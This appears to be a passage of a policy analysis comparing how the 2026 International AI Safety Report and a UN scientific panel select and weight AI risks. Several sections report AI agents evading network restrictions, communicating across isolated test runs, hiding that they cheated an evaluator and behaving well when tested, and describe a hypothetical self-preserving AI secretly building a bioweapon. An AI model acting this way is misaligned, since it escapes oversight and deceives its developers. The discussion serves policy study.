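Supporters of putting the worst outcomes first need a test for which outcomes qualify. Kemp and colleagues limited worst-case warming to the highest level that is "empirically and theoretically plausible", and they counted something as an extinction threat only if it was a plausible and significant contributor to the total risk. They conceded that "plausible" and "significant" are ambiguous. In their reply to Burgess and colleagues, they also distanced themselves from "completely speculative doom mongering".

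For AI, writers could make the test stricter by requiring a causal pathway and asking that someone could look for evidence of each step. In the United Nations announcement, Bengio named three conditions for loss of control. The AI system must have a goal people did not intend, be able to pursue it, and operate somewhere that lets it do so. All three conditions were met outside a laboratory in the summer of 2026. The galaxy-destroying machine fails the test because nobody can describe how to build it.

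Extinction would require further steps. In the 2024 essay, Bengio describes an AI system that wants to preserve itself, perhaps because a person gave it that goal, and sees people as a threat because they could turn it off. It could secretly develop a biological weapon and use it without the fear of infection that deters human armies. The break-in does not show that an AI system could do this. The UN panel's brief also separates what the incident shows from where the same mechanisms might lead. A report could likewise mark each step as observed in the world, seen only in laboratories, or assumed.

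A detailed pathway can also mislead, because adding steps often makes a story more convincing even though each one makes it less likely. If loss of control required three independent conditions, each with a 1% chance, the chance of all three would be one in a million. Kemp and colleagues described five stages at which any single failure was enough, so the same 1% chance at each stage gave a total of about 5%. Writers who present a worst case should make clear whether it requires every step or only one.

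A minimum probability would be another limit on which outcomes get priority. In *The risk of climate ruin*, Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) compare climate policy with the rules for insurance companies, which must hold enough capital to make ruin unlikely. They want public debate to settle how large a risk of the worst outcome is acceptable. Suppose a society would accept at most a 0.1% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The median estimates of both the AI experts and the superforecasters are above that threshold, so extinction would get priority whichever group was right. With a threshold of 1%, its priority would depend on which group the report's writers believed. The method still needs estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unreliable, but those estimates only have to be accurate enough to show whether the risk is above the threshold.

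Worst cases also need regular review. Hausfather and colleagues report that after climate modellers dropped a high-emissions scenario in a new paper, the American president announced that the UN's top climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had to explain that it had written neither the paper nor the scenario. An AI report that began with extinction would be open to the same attack whenever its writers revised their account of how extinction could happen. They could reduce that danger by dating each worst case, naming the researchers who proposed it, and stating in advance what evidence would lead them to drop it.

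## The case for concentrating on what is least understood, and for separate reports

The 2026 safety report focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, largely because people understand those least. It does not select topics by strength of evidence, expected harm or worst outcome. In the foreword, Bengio argued that rigorous analysis "can be especially valuable" where uncertainty is high.

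Bengio and colleagues also tied the choice to the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration, in which governments emphasised frontier risks such as misuse and problems of control, and separately recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues covered the frontier risks and left the broader effects to others, including the UN panel. Their rule therefore works only if someone else covers what they leave out. A group of researchers had proposed such an arrangement 18 months earlier.

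### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma arises because evidence about AI takes time to collect and AI keeps changing in the meantime. Waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm, but Bengio and colleagues point out that acting early is risky too, since a government may lock in measures that don't work.

The labour market is a good example. At the launch of the UN report in July 2026, Bengio said that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two, according to the UN transcript. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow between 11 and 64 times during a two-year study, so the published results would describe much weaker systems than those then in use. The existing findings also conflict. Employment among American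 workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. Bengio thought governments should consider that the early signs might be real, without basing all their decisions on that possibility.

The dilemma is milder for fraud, because it is already clear that criminals use AI to defraud people. Many measures against fraud are also worth having whichever model criminals use.

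### What a page is worth

The reasoning of Bengio's team resembles what decision theorists call the value of information, though the team did not set out a calculation. The value of information is the gain someone can expect from learning a fact before making a choice. If they would make the same choice anyway, the fact has no value in this sense, however important the subject.

Suppose a suspected danger, if real, would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution that costs 10 would fully prevent that loss. Without more information, a government should take the precaution if the probability that the danger is real is above 10%. The last column shows how much the government would save on average by first finding out for certain whether the danger is real. All the numbers are invented.

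| Probability that the danger is real | Best choice now | Expected cost now | Expected cost with certainty | Value of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Wait | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 8% | Wait | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 95% | Act | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

If the precaution costs *c* and the loss *L* has probability *p*, certainty is worth *p*(*L* − *c*) to a government that would otherwise wait and (1 − *p*)*c* to one that would otherwise act. Certainty is worth most near the 10% threshold, where the government is most likely to choose wrongly.

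No chapter offers certainty. Suppose an official initially puts the risk at 8%, and reading a chapter has a one-in-five chance of raising that estimate to 20% and otherwise lowers it to 5%. The chapter is then worth 2, because one time in five it leads the government to spend 10 and avoid an expected loss of 20. If the chapter could only move the estimate to 7% or 9%, it would be worth nothing, because the government would wait either way.

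A page is also more useful if readers can't easily learn the facts elsewhere. An interior ministry probably has its own figures on fraud, but few ministries can test whether an AI model is hiding its abilities. The UN panel says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, which supports the 2026 rule.

But the least understood topics are not always at the frontier. The UN panel lists the environment among the areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, because nobody measures AI's use of energy and water in a standard way. Governments are deciding now whether to approve data centres, so better information could change their decisions. By this reasoning, the 2026 safety report should have covered the environment, but it dropped the topic. The panel also says most evidence on AI's impacts comes from rich, English-speaking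 countries. For an official in Senegal, the hardest facts to find might be about harms already happening there.

Even the best-known present harms are only partly understood. Bengio and colleagues write that scams and non-consensual sexual images are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. An official who plans to act on fraud may therefore not know whether to spend one million pounds or a hundred million.

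### Why readers may mistake the choice for a ranking

A doctor may spend most of an appointment on an unclear scan and one minute on a broken leg, although the leg needs treatment today. The patient knows the scan took longer because it was unclear, but someone who read only the doctor's notes might conclude that the leg was a minor problem.

The invented example shows how much the value of information about a danger can differ from the danger's importance. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, certainty about the 0.1% danger would be worth 0.99 instead of 0.09, or 11 times as much. Certainty about the 95% danger would still be worth 0.5, because the government would act in any case. If a report divided its space by the value of information, an almost certain harm could become ten times worse and get no more pages. For unlikely dangers, though, severity raises the value of information, so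 a reader who takes a long section as a sign of a serious risk will sometimes be right.

The wording of the 2026 executive summary makes this mistake easier to make. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that governments started the series so that institutions could act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which is the language of expected harm. They also say the less certain emerging risks "could be severe".

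In a separate foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, described a broader report than the contents page suggests. He wrote that it reviews wider impacts including "concentration of power", but the 2026 edition has no section on that. He also wrote that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Those concerns are close to the subject of another dropped section, on the global AI divide.

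### The Carnegie proposal for two reports

In July 2024, when only the interim safety report existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford University's Martin School held a workshop on what should come next. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) drew on the discussion to propose two reports. Two of its 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the 2026 safety report.

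They argued that no single body could do the whole job, because its requirements conflict. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped shape, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the conclusions. A broad report appeals to more countries but is harder to keep coherent. Peer-reviewed research is the traditional basis for such reports, but much of the newest information about AI belongs to companies.

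Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted the UN to produce a broad report with its member states, on the model of the IPCC. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and a full assessment takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would separately publish a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have little other influence. This independence would let the scientists discuss forecasts and scenarios, which are easy to politicise.

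Pouget and colleagues warned that the narrow report's scope could amount to "an implicit prioritization of advanced AI risks on the global stage". This might frustrate countries that worry more about missing the benefits of AI, including China, France and many poor countries. But if the report were broadened, Britain and the United States could object that it diluted the discussion of risk. Pouget and colleagues thus expected readers to see the choice of topics as a ranking, and they relied on the broad UN report to correct that impression.

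### What governments set up instead

| | Carnegie's UN report | Actual UN panel | Carnegie's independent report | 2026 safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text | Scientists and member states | 40 experts | Independent academics | Writing team led by Bengio |
| Scope | Wide range of risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | Risks of advanced AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
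| Timing | Cycle of several years | Annual | At least annual | About a year after the first edition |
| Host | UN | UN | A permanent international body | Staff from a British government institute and a Quebec research institute |

The largest difference is at the UN, where the General Assembly created something close to what Pouget and colleagues had advised against, a purely scientist-led report. They thought such a report might dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that member states can give. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The bloc wanted governments to have a loose administrative link to the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments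 also could not agree on detailed operating rules, so they passed a vague resolution.

At the launch, Bengio defended the panel's independence, arguing that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. People who had seen governments wrangle over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep the two apart. Governments have their own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held once a year for up to two days. The UN General Assembly requires the panel to present its annual report there, and the co-chairs can also answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year. Governments therefore discuss the findings after publication instead of negotiating them beforehand. This is faster, but it gives officials less reason to feel that the conclusions are theirs.

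The prediction about dilution was partly right. Co-chair Maria Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree they "build toward the center", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report the minimum that all of them accepted. That method suits well-established harms better than poorly understood ones, where an official most needs to know what the experts disagree about. A critique in Tech Policy Press objects that the panel presented a smooth consensus although its job included documenting disagreement. This is a good argument for keeping an independent report on the frontier. Still, the panel did not play down catastrophe in its summary, where about a quarter of the sentences on risk are about the control of AI systems.

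Bengio's two posts also link the reports more closely than their separate origins suggest. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the two bodies share some experts, but didn't want the UN to rely on the independent report alone for information on advanced AI. The UN panel cites the 2026 safety report in at least seven places, including on the evidence dilemma. A minister who finds the same argument in both documents should not treat it as two independent findings. But Bengio's influence at the UN has limits, because he is one of 40 panel members and shares the chair with Ressa.

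### Whether the dropped subjects reappeared

The 2026 safety report came out in February, and the UN panel held its first meeting on 3 March. When the writers dropped bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, the body they named as covering broader concerns had therefore not yet met. Its July report covers these four subjects only briefly:

| Subject | 2025 safety report | UN preliminary report, July 2026 |
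|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 pages | Short points in several sections, with no figures on hiring or lending |
| Privacy | 5 pages | Short points on surveillance and data collection |
| Environment | 11 pages | One four-sentence point and one entry in the list of evidence gaps |
| Copyright | 5 pages | Two passing mentions |

The panel says that evidence of discriminatory outcomes is growing and cites three papers, but doesn't describe their findings. It gives much more detail on one kind of unfairness, the poor performance of AI in most of the world's languages. The point on the environment mentions energy, water, emissions and electronic waste but gives no amounts. An official who wanted to know how much electricity AI uses would have to go back to the 2025 edition or look elsewhere.

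The UN panel's report gives more detail on two other dropped subjects than on bias or privacy. It has a section on the concentration of AI development and another on the AI divide, both with figures. For example, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Bengio said both subjects were among those that countries asked about most when the co-chairs met member states in New York in June.

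The UN panel had little time, and its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, but the safety report could have allowed for this. Pouget and colleagues had advised keeping the British-led process going until other bodies were established, and the same caution would have justified a page or two on each dropped subject until the panel was ready. The panel's future is also uncertain, because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms during a review in the session that begins in September 2027.

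Shorter thematic briefs could fill some of the gaps sooner. The topics the panel named in July included only one of the four subjects, the environment. The other topics were uses of AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The panel could still publish a brief on another of the four subjects.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead devoted its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to loss of control, which already had eight pages in the safety report. According to the brief, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions between May and July, communicated across test runs that were supposed to be separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. In late September, the brief was still the only one on the panel's website.

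Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel picked this incident over others, and why it presented a familiar failure of security and oversight as a new problem with AI agents. In their view, companies' liability for their own conduct is already reason enough to act, without a disputed story about catastrophe.

The value of information is a reasonable defence of the panel. The incident was new, few governments could have investigated it themselves, and the findings might change how they regulate AI agents. The United Nations announcement also says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, which is part of the critics' explanation. But the brief did not address the subjects that the safety report had left to others. Oweke also notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports,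 so the panel used its less scrutinised format for one of the least understood risks.

Some subjects, such as autonomous weapons, have no place in either report. The panel is not allowed to deal with military uses of AI, and the 2026 safety report has no section on autonomous weapons.

### Which report reaches ministers

The UN report reaches governments more directly. On launch day, Secretary-General António Guterres said it was going to every government, and Ressa called governments its primary audience. The safety report depends more on individuals. About 30 countries nominated experts to advise Bengio, and those experts are expected to share and promote the findings at home. The British minister Kanishka Narayan also wrote in a foreword that India's AI summit would showcase the 2026 edition.

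A country outside that group may have nobody assigned to promote the safety report. Its ministers are more likely to receive the UN report, which has one short point on the environment and almost nothing on copyright. They may not read the report they receive, but delivery does affect which one they have at hand when a question comes up.

The brief on loss of control had an even better chance of reaching ministers, because the panel released it as a separate document on 21 September, when world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly.

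### Comparing risks across two reports

An official with money for one new team may have to choose between discrimination by AI and loss of control. The safety report has a full section on loss of control and none on discrimination. The UN report mentions both but covers discrimination too briefly to show how common or damaging it is. The two bodies also define loss of control differently, sort risks into different categories and use no common scale for evidence or severity.

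The 2025 edition didn't rank its 13 risks either, so splitting the work did not remove a ready-made comparison. But that edition had a section on each risk, so an official could at least compare them within one document.

The two bodies could restore the comparison without merging their reports by publishing a shared table that lists every risk in either report, the strength of the evidence, the possible severity and where to find the details. Pouget and colleagues suggested a formal agreement between the two bodies, which could provide for such a table. They also warned that pressure to harmonise findings could compromise the independent report, so each body should enter its own grades. Where the grades differed, officials would know what to ask both bodies.

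## The case against separating present harms from catastrophic risks

Some researchers object to separating present harms, such as discrimination, from catastrophic risks, such as loss of control, even if both appear in the same table. Some argue that present harms could build up into a catastrophe. Others argue that the same faults in AI systems cause small harms now and could cause a disaster later. If either group is right, it makes little sense to sort risks into two kinds and then argue about how many pages each deserves.

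### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is one sudden event. The standard example is a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which kills people so that nobody can switch it off and turns the world's resources into paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a major effect.

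To illustrate the second kind, she imagines the world in 2040:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe. Criminals have hacked household devices and linked them into networks that can attack infrastructure. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
2. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
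3. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable.
4. Protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people, which makes it harder to restore order.
5. Errors in AI systems that used to be minor now disrupt health care and communications.
6. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

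The 2026 safety report has sections on manipulation, cyberattacks and jobs, which are all part of Kasirzadeh's scenario. But it dropped privacy and bias, which cover much of what she means by surveillance and rights infringement. If she is right, dropping these two present harms also removed part of the report's coverage of a possible catastrophe.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a route to catastrophe that involves no attack. Companies use AI widely, it displaces workers, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper calls this gradual loss of control. All three safety reports cover labour markets and loss of control in separate sections, but on this account the two can be stages of one process.

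Harm that builds up slowly is also easy to overlook. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that people can imagine and discuss a single catastrophic event more easily than gradual harm from everyday use, where no one event clearly breaks a rule. Writers who rely on records of separate incidents could miss this kind of harm.

### Weak links in the chain

Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she gives no probability for it. She sees no inherent reason to think an accumulative catastrophe less plausible than a decisive one, but both could be very unlikely. The scenario also doesn't really show that small harms are enough. She argues that once society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could bring it down, but the disturbance in her story is an attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society.

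She does answer the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt every other. However, the pandemic also showed that societies can survive such a crisis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the move from local failure to global catastrophe and the move from global catastrophe to existential outcome as separate steps, and a report would need evidence for each.

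People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in Kasirzadeh's scenario every reaction makes the danger worse and nobody organises effectively to stop it. Kasirzadeh's diagram does allow for local recoveries, though its overall trend is towards collapse. Jedlička thinks history is much less orderly, because people resist technologies, redirect them or change their minds about them. But Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

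The accumulative view could change how a report divides its space by expected harm, but nobody knows by how much. In the earlier invented example, fraud had an expected harm of 1 and loss of control had a severity of 10,000. If fraud also raised the chance of an equally severe collapse by one in 10,000, its expected harm would double to 2. But if loss of control had a probability of 1%, its expected harm would be 100, and fraud would still get less than 2% of the space. Researchers have no way to measure whether fraud raises the chance of collapse by one in 10,000, by ten times that or not at all.

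### What AI safety researchers study

The argument about shared faults is easier to check, because it should show up in what researchers work on. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research on AI safety, mainly peer-reviewed. They searched two databases in November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They found another 117 by following references from 11 influential works, and kept 383 papers after screening.

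Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks in the AI safety papers they reviewed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, where a model fails because its data are messy or unusual. Next came a lack of monitoring, which includes privacy violations and models whose workings nobody understands. The few papers directly about existential risk belonged to the least common type, undesirable behaviour. They conclude that AI safety continues the work that engineers have long done on aircraft and other technologies, and that people should not equate it with preventing extinction.

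The sample is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. It leaves out online forums and most preprints, where AI safety researchers publish much of their work. The search for "robust" may also have brought in many papers on messy data, although the reviewers kept only those that gave safety as a motive. A model that misreads a blurred image is not the kind of present harm that campaigners complained about in 2023. The reviewers also excluded any paper limited to one narrow application, which could have removed work on hiring or lending. So the review shows that much AI safety research is about ordinary technical failures, but it doesn't show that this research covers fraud, discrimination or job losses.

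In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the size of the harm, so it covers present harms as well as catastrophic risks. They defend this definition mainly as useful, because a narrower one can keep people who study bias or privacy out of policy discussions. The definition would not make every harm equally urgent, since they want people to judge each project on its merits.

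### Two studies of the research divide

If the problems overlap so much, one might expect AI ethics and AI safety researchers to work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this by mapping which researchers had written papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9% both.

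Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The few links between the two fields depended on a small number of people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers.

But the concentration of these chains among a few researchers is mostly a feature of academic networks in general. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 1% of researchers were still on 53% of the chains. A better sign of a divide is that only 17% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with about 22% under random labels, though that gap is not enormous. Half of the researchers in the network had also used keywords from both fields, so many don't clearly belong to either side.

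Roytburg and Miller say the divide has led international reports to largely neglect bias, and they cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. But that edition gave bias nearly as many pages as loss of control. Their criticism fits the 2026 edition much better, which came out two months after their paper.

Co-authorship shows who works together, not whether they study the same things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at the problems themselves. They compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, which they took from their earlier collection and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They classified the risks and remedies in each paper by reading its title and abstract. Several problems appeared in both fields, usually with a different emphasis:

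| Shared problem | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models nobody understands | Explanations that people can act on | Monitoring and controlling a model from the inside |
| Poor tests of AI systems | Whether outcomes are fair | Weak performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their use |
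| Secrecy about training data | Copyright and abusive material | What models memorise and learn to do |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether a system remains fair | Whether it keeps working |

Other topics hardly overlapped. Only the ethics papers used words such as "injustice" and "facial recognition", and only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risk or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

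Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score each paper on how much it discussed the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 built real connections between them, and 32 mainly attacked the other field. None of those 59 papers dealt with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Connections between the fields were more common in work on whose values an AI system should follow.

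The 95.4% figure depends on how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored disengagement. They describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring also counts papers that had no reason to mention them. They checked 272 of the model's scores, and at first their own scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement rose after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the final check was not fully independent.

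The two studies support cooperation on tools such as audits and explanations. They don't show that the harms themselves are connected, because the same tools can help with unrelated problems.

### A chapter on deceptive behaviour

A report could follow these overlaps by organising its chapters around mechanisms, or around the systems that AI might damage. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* offers one model, from outside AI, that breaks each scenario into the critical system that fails, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the reason people fail to prevent it. For example, if nobody has the technology to deflect an asteroid, its impact could spread dust worldwide and block the sunlight that crops need. According to the paper, describing scenarios this way can reveal risk factors that several of them share and gaps in what researchers know.

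The framework is for global disasters, but its questions also work for smaller harms. A chapter on deceptive or misleading behaviour by AI systems could compare two cases:

| | Chatbot that flatters a distressed user | Agent that hides its actions from testers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cause | Training that rewards answers people like | Training that rewards passing a test, even by cheating |
| What fails | The user's judgement or health | The developer's oversight |
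| How harm could spread | Millions of people use the same model | Many copies run at once or break into other systems |
| Why safeguards could miss it | Each answer may look harmless on its own | The agent may behave well when it detects a test |
| Evidence in 2026 | Recorded deaths, with the chatbot's role often unclear | Laboratory tests and the break-in by OpenAI's agents |

Some present harms and some catastrophic risks may both arise because a system learns to produce what an assessor approves of instead of what the assessor wants. The current division of research into AI safety and AI ethics hides this connection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found sycophancy listed under AI safety and emotional over-reliance on AI listed under AI ethics, although both can occur in the same person's conversation with a chatbot.

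Deception and discrimination may also share a remedy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers doubt whether watching a model's behaviour is enough to rule out deception, or discrimination that depends on how the model reaches its decisions. Researchers hope that tools for examining a model's internal workings might help with both, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not test this.

Material for such a chapter would probably come from the 2026 safety report's sections on reliability, human autonomy and loss of control, which total 20 pages. Scams would go elsewhere, because in a scam a person deceives the victim and the AI system is only a tool.

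A report could also organize its chapters by affected system. A chapter on finance could cover deepfake scams, biased lending, unstable automated trading and attacks on banks, so a finance ministry could read one chapter instead of parts of four. But neither this arrangement nor one with a chapter on deception avoids the need to divide space between present harms and catastrophic risks. Someone would still have to decide how many pages of the deception chapter to give to chatbots and how many to agents that evade control, and readers would find it harder to see that decision.

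### Risks that share little

Some risks have no useful mechanism in common. A data centre's water use, for example, has almost nothing to do with an AI-designed virus. Catastrophes also differ from one another. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists disrupted transport, failed energy systems, new pathogens and military escalation, and argues that each has its own causes and possibly its own pattern of losses. A single chapter on all four would need a different account of each.

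The remedies also differ. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa, argues that governments can in principle address near-term harms through domestic regulation and cooperation with companies, while longer-term risks from more capable systems require international coordination. Even Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction between her two kinds of catastrophe. She wants central, international control to prevent decisive catastrophes, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of regulators in different sectors to watch for accumulating harm.

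Sometimes a remedy for one harm makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language in AI models had biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups. A merged chapter would be a good place to explain such conflicts, since writers who cover each harm separately may not notice them.

The larger danger of merging present harms with catastrophic risks is that it can hide how much the evidence for them differs. Each step in Kasirzadeh's story sounds about as solid as the one before, but deepfakes and hacked devices are already documented, while the 40% job loss and the final collapse are assumptions. Readers may find the assumptions more credible because they appear alongside documented harms, and a sceptic who rejects the collapse may also dismiss the documented harms that lead up to it.

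Merging the two categories could also change why a report covers present harms. Someone denied a loan because of a biased model is harmed whether or not society later collapses. If a report covered discrimination only as an early stage of a catastrophe, it would drop the topic once researchers found the connection to be weak.

Writers can avoid both problems by keeping a separate, graded entry for each risk and adding a short chapter on what several risks share. The interim safety report came close to this with its pages on factors that worsen several risks. Grey and Segerie call such factors "risk amplifiers" and list competitive pressure, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of coordination. A company that rushes out a product may skip tests for both bias and dangerous abilities, so a page about that rush covers more than one kind of harm.

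## Whether readers take space as a sign of importance

People who argue about whether to merge or separate risks, and how many pages each should get, assume that an official who reads more about one risk will take it more seriously. Psychologists and media researchers have tested similar assumptions using share prices, job offers and election news. None of the studies below tested people reading an AI risk assessment, so they are only indirect evidence of how officials might react.

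### Estimates that follow the list

People's estimates of how likely something is depend partly on how someone else has divided up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005) demonstrated this effect, which they call partition dependence, in the five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They think people start by giving every category on a list an equal chance, then adjust too little for what they know.

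Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe two of these studies in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research*. In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study this kind of judgement professionally, estimated how likely the society's membership in five years was to fall in each of five ranges. For half of them, only one range was above 1,000 members, so equal shares would have given that outcome 20%. For the other half, four ranges were above 1,000, so equal shares would have given it 80%. The median estimates for that outcome were 12% and 27%. The experts were far from dividing the probability equally, but the median was still more than twice as high in the second group.

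Knowledge made a large difference in the other study. Business students estimated the chance that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below. Some saw four ranges with one covering this outcome, and others saw four ranges with three covering it. For the Jakarta index, which most of them knew nothing about, the median estimates were 25% and 75%, the same as if each range were equally likely. For the American NASDAQ index, which they knew fairly well, the median estimates were 25% and 50%.

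An official in an interior ministry may be familiar with fraud, as those students were with NASDAQ, but know little about loss of control, as they knew little about Jakarta. If so, a report's list of risks would influence the official most on loss of control, where the evidence is hardest to judge.

Adding headings may affect readers more than naming more examples under one heading. Fox and Clemen asked people how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would come top of the next business school ranking. Listing each school separately raised the estimates, but naming Harvard, Stanford and others within that single category did not. By analogy, mentioning scams, blackmail and sexual images under one heading in the 2026 safety report would not make readers think fraud more likely, but giving each its own heading might.

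A 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein suggests what might happen when a report drops a topic from its list of risks. The researchers asked people to estimate the chances of various reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed specific causes from the list, people should have moved all of those causes' probability to "all other causes", but they moved only part of it there and spread the rest over the causes still listed. Readers of the 2026 safety report might likewise give more weight to the eight risks that remain, rather than keep bias and privacy in mind as "other risks".

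The effect is probably real but smaller than the early studies suggested. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) summarises a study in which Ding and Feldman repeated one early set of experiments with 603 Americans. They found partition dependence in most of the scenarios, but of the 11 effects they measured, seven were in the same direction as the originals but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero. Zax, Bass and colleagues tried to reproduce a related finding about choices, using sweets spread across several bowls. They found no clear effect in three experiments with 300 people, though they did not question partition dependence in general.

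### Splitting a goal into parts

Lists also affect how governments judge the importance of each risk. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied what happens when an objective appears as two narrower ones. They asked eight groups of business students how much different features of a future job mattered to them. The three basic objectives were job security, income and career opportunities, and the groups saw these at different levels of detail.

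One group gave job security a weight of 0.30 out of a total of 1. Another group weighted two parts of it separately, giving 0.20 to the stability of the firm and 0.24 to the security of their own job. Together these came to 0.44, almost 50% more, although the jobs were the same. Researchers call this splitting bias. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, attribute it to people starting with equal weights and not adjusting them enough, which is much how Fox and Clemen explain partition dependence.

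The way options are grouped can also affect how people divide money, which is closer to what a minister has to decide. In an experiment described by Fox and colleagues, managers studying for an MBA divided an invented company's capital. The company had three divisions and six regional subdivisions, and its American health care business was both a division and a subdivision. That business got a median of 33% of the capital when the managers divided it among the three divisions, but 20% when they divided it among the six subdivisions.

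### Equal shares in the safety reports

The 2025 safety report covered 13 risks and the 2026 edition covered eight. If readers gave every risk an equal share of their concern, the share for loss of control would have risen from 8% to 13% without any new evidence about it.

Both editions also sort their risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A reader might first divide their concern equally among the groups, then divide each group's share among the risks in it. Another experiment in the chapter by Fox and colleagues provides some evidence that people do this. Business students divided retirement savings between two investment firms and then among the firms' funds. They put a median of 38% into a property fund when it was the only fund its firm offered, but 20% or 24% when the firm also offered a second fund.

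In 2025 loss of control was one of three malfunctions, so this method would give it one-ninth of the space. In 2026 it was one of two, so it would get one-sixth. The table compares these figures with its actual share in each year.

| Share for loss of control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every risk | 8% | 13% |
| Equal shares for the three groups, then within each | 11% | 17% |
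| Actual share of summary sentences | 8% | 13% |
| Actual share of risk pages | 11% | 16% |

Grouping would increase the labour market's share even more, from 6% in 2025 to 17% in 2026, because it went from being one of six systemic risks to one of two. Its section got shorter over the same period.

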